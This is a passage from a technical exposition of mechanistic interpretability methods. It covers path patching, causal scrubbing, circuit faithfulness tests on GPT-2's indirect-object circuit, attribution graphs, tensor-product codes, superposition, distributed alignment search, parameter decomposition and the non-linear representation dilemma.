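Activation patching doesn't show which route the effect takes, because everything after the changed head can respond. Path patching isolates one route, from a sender head to a receiver. For example, the receiver could be a name mover's query, which helps determine which tokens the name mover attends to. The method works as follows:

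1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the other version and all other heads fixed at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to this recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

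Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the name movers by path patching to the logits, then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 by patching to the name movers' queries. When they changed the signal along this route, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they called the four heads S-inhibition heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later presented the technique as a general way to state and test claims about where a behaviour comes from.

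Path patching supports the claimed order of steps better than activation patching does, but the architecture already fixes some of that order, since a head in layer 9 can't influence one in layer 7. Path patching also shows that the connection between two heads matters for the task. It treats the MLP layers along a route as part of the route, so it could miss an important step inside one of them.

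### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, uses a complete hypothesis about a network to predict which activations can be replaced without affecting the network's behaviour. Wang and most of his co-authors also worked at Redwood.

The researcher hypothesizes which aspect of the input matters for each part of the network, then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input that has the same value for that aspect. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

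For instance, if the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the first "John", their output on a sentence with different names in the same positions should work just as well. In the table above, random names with the original position reduce the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a drop of about 31%. A full causal scrub would make such replacements throughout the network at once. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of separate paths through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers.

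A hypothesis that passes the test has left out little that matters, but that may be because it is vague. At the extreme, someone could claim that every part of the network depends on the whole input. No permitted replacement would then change anything, so the hypothesis would pass automatically.

People have also disputed whether causal scrubbing can distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. The online post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* claimed it can't. A commenter replied that it can tell quicksort from mergesort, two ways of sorting a list, provided the hypothesis breaks the procedure into steps.

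The commenter seems right about sorting, because mergesort and quicksort group inputs differently. Mergesort sorts each half of a list and merges the results, so the lists 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 lead to the same sorted halves. A quicksort that divides a list around its first number would divide the first list around 3 and the second around 1. Swapping the network's states between these lists could therefore be harmless if it runs mergesort but harmful if it runs this quicksort.

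But the post's claim holds for the two algorithms this question began with, 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1). Two inputs with the same value of 2x, or of x + 1, must have the same x. So whichever value the hidden unit is supposed to carry, causal scrubbing can only replace its activation with an identical one, and both hypotheses pass in either network.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to evaluate a circuit as a whole. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well with the rest of the model ablated as the full model does. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary.

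To test faithfulness, the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, and the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. This supports the claim that the 26 heads suffice, but only with help from the other heads' average outputs and all the MLP layers. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two independent mechanisms and either one is enough to get the answer, a circuit with only one of them is still faithful. But if we remove that mechanism's heads from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model continues to work. A circuit is complete only if it and the model respond similarly no matter which heads we remove from both.

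There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. Removing random combinations or entire classes affected the circuit and the model similarly. However, when Wang and colleagues searched for combinations that would expose a difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. When testing for minimality, they found that each head mattered in some situation, though the least important ones changed the score by only about 1% of its original value.

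"Interpretability in the Wild" compares its proposed circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the proposed circuit's differs by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the simpler circuit, although it omits heads that clearly influence the answer.

A more basic problem is that faithfulness doesn't test the claimed steps of the algorithm. A critic could accept all 26 heads but think that the S-inhibition heads point the name movers to Mary's slot instead of steering them away from John's. The circuit would score 87% on either account, because the score depends only on which heads stay in. Reversing the position signal doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since with two slots, avoiding one amounts to choosing the other. Testing sentences with a third name might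 distinguish them.

Some steps in the explanation have separate evidence. For example, the researchers tested whether the name movers copy names in general by simulating full attention to a name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other steps are less certain. The researchers didn't examine the duplicate token heads' weights to see how these heads detect repetition, or find out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

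The algorithm led to a new prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the idea that repetition matters. But read literally, the algorithm leaves no name to output when both are repeated. The model still preferred "Mary" in 77% of those passages, so it must use something else as well.

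### How the circuit fared in later tests

Miller and colleagues showed that the 87% score depends heavily on how one runs the test. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and fell when they used resample ablation or ablated heads at every token position. When they ablated individual connections at specific positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%. The isolated circuit then favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so despite the high score it matched the model poorly.

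Averages can hide large differences between prompts. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many of the prompts, and calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging raised the score considerably. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses that method. It calculates faithfulness for each pair of sentences, averages the results and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

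Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three statistical tests. On a random sentence, an ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it. Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should no longer track the full model's. Each of the circuit's connections should also matter more than a randomly added one. Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little loss. But it was still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

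*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. The IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation and agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but it gave the same wrong answer on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The model rarely makes mistakes on this task, so they barely affect the average, and a circuit that always chose the right name would also score very well.

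Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by adding 63 heads at specific token positions. On new prompts, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. They conclude that matching a model's errors is necessary for explaining its behaviour but not sufficient. Checking errors is a useful addition to faithfulness because it tests the circuit on prompts the model gets wrong, where a circuit that solved the task correctly would not match the model.

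They found similar gaps on some tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 collection for comparing methods. On a set of difficult science questions, for example, a circuit with 1% of the connections in a Gemma model preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap exists because errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When the researchers compared correct and wrong answers that were equally close, the gap shrank on several benchmark tasks but persisted for the IOI circuits.

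Automatic methods also use faithfulness to search for circuits, so it matters whether better circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. Among circuits from four automatic methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. When they compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation but 33.9% under mean ablation.

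Geng and colleagues blame the ablation itself, which gives the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. As evidence, they report that restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent wrong choices they had selected. But their measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers also relies on resample ablation, so it is not fully independent. Part of the disagreement may come from using two reasonable scores, one for the answer and one for the full set of output probabilities.

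A circuit may also fit only the sentences that researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. An automatic method found one of these circuits using indirect object identification (IOI) sentences with two people. Its faithfulness score was 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Even the first score is close to zero, so the circuit was probably inadequate for the two-person sentences too.

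Applying Wang and colleagues' criteria to newer models and broader tasks can produce much larger circuits. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. A set of 189 did better than the intact model, but the paper acknowledges that this circuit is no longer sparse.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, make a narrower claim that they can establish with a known error rate. They replace the activations of a set of heads with those from another prompt, and look for the smallest set for which this changes the answer to match that prompt more often than a chosen threshold. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate. In newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified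 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A certificate shows that a small set of heads carries the answer, but an explanation of how the model reached that answer needs separate evidence.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, gives separate scores for whether a circuit causally explains a behaviour and whether it is sufficient in isolation.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

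Attention heads are large components that can do several things at once. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features more specific than heads contribute to a model's answer to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describe versions of the method.

The method first trains transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. These take the place of the MLPs in a replacement model. The imitation is imperfect, so the method adds an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP outputs 10 and its transcoder outputs 8, the error term is 2, which brings the replacement model's value to 10. On another prompt, the MLP might output 7 and the transcoder 6. Keeping the old error term would then give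 8 instead of 7, so the correction is valid only for the prompt it came from.

The method also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation steps at their values for that prompt, which makes the effects of features on one another additive. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature, and the sum of all such contributions is exactly the next feature's input before its activation function. Researchers then remove the weaker features and connections to get a readable graph.

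The error terms carry part of the computation, but nobody knows what they represent. If much of an answer depends on them, the graph leaves much of it unexplained. Researchers can test how much they matter by running a replacement model without them. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this for an image generator, replacing all 32 of its MLPs, and got images that were qualitatively the same as the originals but not identical. This result is encouraging, but similar images are only weak evidence that the two models run similar algorithms.

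The contributions in a graph add up by construction, so the fact that they add up can't confirm that the original model works the same way. To check a connection, researchers go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress the direction that corresponds to a feature, and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. The original model's attention patterns and MLPs can respond to the intervention, so the prediction can fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study of whether language models plan their rhymes. The study required both that a feature for the planned word was active before the model wrote the word and that the feature had a causal effect on the word.

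Fixing the attention patterns would seriously limit a graph of the IOI task. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John could show the name movers carrying "Mary" to the output, but it would not explain why they attend to Mary. The S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph would omit the step that rules out John. Suppressing a feature for the repeated name in the original model could still change the answer, even if the graph showed no path for that effect.

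## Codes spread over many units

Attention heads and features are easy to change in an experiment, but a network may not store each of an algorithm's values in a separate part. In a distributed code, changing one unit changes several values at once. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were already debating in the 1980s whether such a code can contain symbols at all, and much of what they said applies to claims to have found a variable inside a trained network.

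### Do the parts have to be present?

People who can understand "the dog chases the cat" can also understand "the cat chases the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, called this property systematicity. They explained it by proposing that the mental symbol for each sentence contains symbols for the dog and the cat, much as a written sentence contains words, and that thinking depends on how these parts are arranged. They challenged connectionists to explain systematicity in some other way.

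The challenge is a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises and then rejects. If neural networks only associate unstructured representations, they can't account for much of cognition. If they process structured ones, they merely implement a classical system, and we learn nothing new about thought from them. McLaughlin (2009) still defended the challenge two decades later in *Systematicity redux*.

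In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky offered a way to store structured information without giving any word its own units. Suppose "dog" has the code (2, 1) and "cat" has the code (1, 3), while the role of chaser has the code (1, 1) and the role of being chased has the code (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, we multiply each number in the word's code by each number in the role's code, which gives activations for four units. To store "The dog chases the cat", we bind "dog" to the chaser role and "cat" to the chased role, then add the two sets of activations unit by unit.

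| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as chaser | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat as chased | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Dog chases cat (sum) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Cat chases dog (sum) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

To find out who is chasing in the third row, we multiply each pair of units by the chaser's code, (1, 1), add the products, and halve the sum. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is the code for "dog". The other role's code gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is the code for "cat". We recover both words exactly, although every unit carries part of each.

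This depends on the two role codes being orthogonal, or at right angles. If they were (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, the units would hold 3, 1, 4 and 3. Applying the chaser's code, (1, 0), would then give (3, 4), a mixture of dog and cat. Applying (1, −1) would give (2, 1), the code for dog, so the right weights can still recover it. With three roles and only two numbers for each role code, no choice of weights separates all three. The earlier paper *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) describes this as graceful saturation, because larger structures degrade the code gradually.

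The philosopher Tim van Gelder described such codes in general terms. He said that a written sentence has concatenative compositionality, because its parts are physically in it. A code has functional compositionality if reliable, general processes can build it from its parts and get the parts back. For example, we can store the numbers 3 and 1 as 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The numeral 24 contains neither a 3 nor a 1, but we can recover both by counting how many times 24 divides by 2 and by 3. The compressed sentences in Chalmers's 1990 experiment also have functional compositionality.

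Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, thought this was not enough. When someone writes a sentence about a dog, the word "dog" is on the page and can have effects. In the tensor code, the units hold 3, 1, 4 and −2, and the pattern for the dog as chaser (2, 2, 1, 1) doesn't occur anywhere. Something absent can't cause anything, so they concluded that the constituents can't explain what the network does.

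They also argued that systematicity has to follow from a mind's architecture as a matter of natural law. A network that represents one sentence could just as well be wired so that it can't represent the reverse. Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, noted that if they were right, probably no other connectionist system of the time did better than Smolensky's.

The objection about causes looks weak once we consider interventions. Suppose "fox" has the code (4, 0). To replace the dog with a fox, we add 2, 2, −1 and −1 to the four units, which then hold 5, 3, 3 and −3. Reading the chaser now gives (4, 0), while reading who is being chased still gives (1, 3). All four activations changed, but only the chaser is different, and any later step that depends on the chaser will respond. Similarly, a boat crossing a river diagonally has only one motion, but the part of its velocity that points across the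 river determines when it reaches the other bank.

A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the activations 3, 1, 4 and −2 are also the sum of countless other pairs of patterns, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Dog and cat are the relevant parts only if later processes read the activations as that pair, as Clark's use-based criterion would suggest. Someone who claims that a network has such constituents therefore has to find the processes that read them.

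The argument from natural law matters less for deciding which algorithm a particular network runs, because a network can run an algorithm even if no law requires it to. "Mere implementation" isn't a problem either, because we want to know whether the network runs a classical procedure, and it does if it carries out that procedure on distributed codes. The original dispute was about which side had the better theory of the mind, and the two sides never agreed on an answer. A 1994 review, *On being systematically connectionist*, reported that no major defender of the classical view was known to have conceded in print, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution.

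### More features than dimensions

Much interpretability research assumes that networks encode each feature as a direction in activation space, and that distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If all the directions were at right angles, a later unit could read any feature with one weighted sum and pick up nothing from the others. But a space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so a network that encodes more features than that must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

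Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe a small network that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022 to study this. The network compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reproduce them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, W compresses them, Wᵀ expands them again and b is a bias. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions, and the bias is zero. We can set their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's reading is then its own strength minus half the strength of each of the others.

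| Active features | State | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active by itself, the ReLU removes all the interference. When A and B are both active, each reads as 0.5. A process that reads only A can't distinguish this from A being active alone at half strength. A process that uses all three readings could double them when exactly two are positive. When all three features are active at full strength, they cancel out, and no process can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

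How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then A is alone on 98% of the inputs that contain it, and a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU nearly always gives its exact strength. If each is active on half of the inputs, A is alone on only 25% of the inputs that contain it. A feature can therefore be explicit for one range of inputs and not for another, even though the network and its directions are the same. A test for explicit representation based only on the network and its directions can't detect this difference.

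Superposition also makes it harder to swap one value at a time. Suppose B is active alone, so the state is (−0.5, 0.87), and we want to switch A on as well. If we copy the component along A's direction from a run in which A is active, the state becomes (1, 0.87). A now reads as 1, but B's reading has dropped from 1 to 0.25. If both features had been active, each would have read as 0.5. No input produces the swapped state if no feature's strength can exceed 1.

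### Distributed alignment search

Even without superposition, a network may encode a variable along directions that don't line up with any single unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions.

Their simplest example is a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. The network is always right. The algorithm under test stores p and q separately and then combines them, so a natural guess is that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q.

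To test the guess, we run the network on p = 0, q = 1 and replace h₁ with its value from a run where both inputs are 1. With the matching change, the algorithm has p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs yes. But the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs no. The guess is wrong because the hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees recovers p and q. If we replace the first of these coordinates with its value from the other run and then redo the 20-degree rotation, the hidden activations are 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes.

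In this case the right angle is easy to calculate, but in a trained network it has to be searched for. DAS does this as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions to give each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Pick a base input and a source input. Calculate the algorithm's answer to the base input when one variable takes its value from the source input.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the base run's coordinates for that variable with the source run's, undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
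4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that they agree more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, then measure how often the two answers agree.

The final measure is interchange intervention accuracy. If there are n possible inputs and one source for each swap, it is

IIA = (number of base–source pairs for which the answers agree) / n².

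With k sources, the denominator becomes nᵏ⁺¹. The "and" network has four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs. Swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer for only one of them, the pair in the example, so the mistaken guess still scores 15/16, or 94%. With the rotation, the score is 100%. On a simple task, a wrong guess about where the network stores a value can still score fairly high.

Geiger and colleagues then applied DAS to a network trained on the two-pair task. The network had three layers and represented each object as a random vector. It answered perfectly, even for vectors it hadn't seen in training. They tested three algorithms that all solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches and compares the two results. The second stores only whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step.

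For comparison, they also tried to align each variable with a group of units, without a rotation. They did this once by a brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units and once by choosing the units closest to the directions that DAS had found. These are the best scores for the first hidden layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

| Values that the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of units | Units closest to the DAS directions |
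|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Verdict on the first pair | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

No group of units came close to matching the two-verdict algorithm, but a rotation of the same layer matched it perfectly. In later layers, the scores for the two verdicts dropped to between 0.49 and 0.67, perhaps because the network had already started to combine the verdicts.

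The scores come from the examples used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts, so they are somewhat inflated. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which can't do the task. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough layer contains some directions that happen to have the desired effects, and this problem gets much worse when researchers allow more flexible maps than rotations.

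A perfect score can also be misleading about what a state represents. In another experiment, the task for BERT, a language model from 2018, was to classify whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car" because a taxi is a car. DAS found 256 dimensions in layer 9 that matched, with 100% accuracy, a variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second.

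Geiger and colleagues then searched within these dimensions and found that they could split them almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with up to 98% accuracy. Copying both words from one run to another also copies the relation between them, so the swap works even if the network hasn't computed the relation yet. By Kirsh's and Clark's standards, the two words were explicit at that point, but the relation may not have been. The same check failed on the two-pair network, with a score of 0.51, which is good evidence that its first layer had computed whether a pair matches and wasn't just storing the objects.

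Other researchers have since extended the method. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the manual search for the number of dimensions with a mask that the method learns along with the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version that allows any learnable, invertible function and sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

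These versions still give each variable its own subspace, at right angles to the others, so they can't give every feature its own coordinates when features are in superposition. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a rotation can isolate at most two directions at a time. DAS may still find a few variables that matter for one task, because most of a model's features are probably inactive on that task's inputs.

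### When one direction is not enough

Some information can't be represented along a single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the days are evenly spaced, and Monday is at 0 degrees. Tuesday is then at 51 degrees and Sunday at 309 degrees, and both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. With both coordinates, adding two days to any day is a rotation of 103 degrees.

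The circle is evidence against the idea that every feature is one-dimensional. It is still mostly consistent with the broader view that networks encode features linearly, because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace that DAS can swap as a whole.

In the same year, Csordás and colleagues found a more difficult case in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep updating a single state. When they trained these networks to repeat a sequence, the smallest ones stored items at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. They called these codes onions because the items lie in layers.

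We can imitate an onion with one number by writing 3.7 to store 3 followed by 7. Both digits lie along the same direction, so no rotation can separate them, and no fixed weighting of the number extracts the second digit. To recover the 7, we have to identify the 3, subtract it and multiply the rest by ten. The code could still work well for repeating a sequence. If the network removes each item after producing it, the next item is always in the outermost layer when the network needs it, so the 7 becomes easy to use once the 3 is gone.

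An onion code breaks the assumption that each variable has its own linear subspace, so a researcher using DAS with a rotation would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the later items separately. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The networks studied were very small, were not transformers, and were under strong pressure to save space.

### Taking apart the weights

A network can use the overlapping codes of superposition to compute as well as to store values. Suppose it needs six "and" gates, each with two inputs of its own, and has only four hidden units. There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so every gate can have a different pair. Each hidden unit adds up the inputs of the three gates that use it, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Each gate also has an output unit, which adds the values of the gate's two hidden units, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU.

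If both inputs of the gate on units 1 and 2 are on and all other inputs are off, these two units hold 1 and the others hold 0, so the gate outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other gate shares at most one of the two units, so it outputs 0. As with stored features, this works only if the gates are rarely active at the same time. If the gate on units 1 and 2 and the gate on units 3 and 4 both have all their inputs on, all four hidden units hold 1 and all six gates output 1, four of them wrongly.

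Each hidden unit is shared by three gates, so removing one would disable all three. However, the weights into the hidden layer can be split into six matrices, each of which adds up one gate's inputs and sends the sum to that gate's two units. Each matrix has rank one, meaning that it computes one weighted sum and outputs the result along one direction. A researcher could therefore find all six gates by decomposing the weights, even though the layer has only four dimensions.

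DAS starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", so it can't discover an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Several recent methods are meant to work without an algorithm specified in advance. One of them, parameter decomposition, starts from the network's weights. Braun and colleagues aimed to write the weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

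Attribution-based parameter decomposition estimates how much each component contributes to an output, keeps the highest-ranking ones, and trains these to reproduce the output without the rest. It found the right components, up to a small error, in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including a small network for studying superposition. But every component had as many parameters as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right number of components to keep.

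*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) solved both problems by using rank-one pieces and training a second function to predict how far each piece can be reduced without changing the output. If the function predicts 0.2 for a piece, training multiplies that piece by random numbers between 0.2 and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which uses the gradients for individual examples and doesn't try to reconstruct the weights.

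Earlier work applied stochastic parameter decomposition to a single layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a full language model with a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal.

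They require the output to stay the same whichever unimportant components are left in or taken out, and they have a good reason for being so strict. Otherwise, someone could invent a separate component for each training text, choose it to reproduce the network's output on that text, and declare it important for that text only. This decomposition would fit all the training data perfectly, but one could make it without looking inside the network. It is another form of the lookup table from the discussion of tacit knowledge. The requirement rules it out because the components for other texts would interfere when left in.

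The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. The researchers could recognise the roles of many pieces. For example, two pieces in an attention layer together detect the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that heads, the units of the circuit in GPT-2 small, may not be the natural parts of such a computation.

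The decomposition is more faithful on some tests than on others. The original model's average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 2.71, and the decomposed model's was 2.72 with all the pieces present. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with some predicted importance, the error rose to 2.94. The original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training compute, so the missing pieces account for much of what it learned later.

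Deliberate attacks did more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination of removals, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's output and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps, it was 25. The researchers say they want more robustness, though they don't know how much would be enough. They don't want complete robustness, because unused pieces contribute a little interference and an attacker can always add it up.

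They also edited the model by changing one piece of the decomposition so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". This worked, though they chose the example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same thing with fewer side effects.

VPD may not work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that there are usually many ways to break down a weight matrix, and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. Their method, ASPD, therefore ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas VPD relies partly on the output of the whole model.

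To compare the methods, they showed a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one taken from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the success rates:

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues tested only one matrix in each model and compared their own method with a competitor's, so the result needs an independent check. The test measures whether a piece is active on similar passages, which doesn't establish that the model uses it as a unit. Their editing experiments are more relevant. In Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces they had linked to a feature affected that feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as strongly as removing random pieces. For VPD the ratio was 0.9, no better than random.

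ASPD decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into pieces. Its training used no information about the circuit that picks "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, yet it found pieces for detecting repeated names, for induction and for S-inhibition. Removing two of these pieces from the weights of one S-inhibition head largely suppressed the attention pattern that gives the head its role. This supports part of the original account of the circuit at a finer level than whole heads. Some pieces were still too coarse, such as one for "token following a name" where the circuit requires "token after John".

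The improvement has two drawbacks. ASPD pairs every piece with exactly one activation feature, so any mistakes in how the activations were divided into features carry over to the pieces, and a circle or an onion code would fit poorly. ASPD also leaves out VPD's requirement that the pieces withstand removal in any combination, which was the protection against lookup tables.

Neither method yet produces an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues can draw a graph of how strongly each piece influences later ones, but they stress that the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output, because it leaves out how the influences combine. For the network with six gates, such a graph could show that two inputs affect an output, but not whether the output requires both or only one.

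## When a flexible mapping makes any algorithm fit

Rotating a layer's activations can reveal variables that no group of units carries, but it can't separate the items in an onion code. A more flexible alignment map, one that can bend and stretch the activation space as well as turn it, could separate them, but a map that is flexible enough will fit any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and test how far it holds for maps that researchers can train.

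### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns alignment maps that lose no information. Such a map turns a layer's activations into the same number of new values, and its inverse turns them back. Each variable of the algorithm has some of the new values to itself. Swaps work as in distributed alignment search, with this map in place of the rotation. According to the theorem, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is a map under which every such swap has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps of several variables at once. The assumptions are:

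1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer can still lead to every answer. For each answer, some state of the layer makes the later layers prefer it to all the others, without a tie.
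4. The network has room for the algorithm. It needs a separate slot for each variable, in the right order, and a spare slot in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but note exceptions. For example, a layer of ReLU units could merge two inputs. But they prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights merges no inputs with probability 1, because a merge would require some weight to take one exact value from a continuous range. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose final state has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, because some tokens may then never get the highest score, though this seems to be rare in practice.

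### Why the proof works

The idea is easiest to see in a single layer whose state is mapped to two values, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare. Every input produces its own state, so if the inputs are numbered from 1, the map can give the state for input 1 the code (1, 1), the state for input 2 the code (2, 2), and so on. Either number identifies the input, so the first number alone is enough to work out the value that any variable of any algorithm should have for that input.

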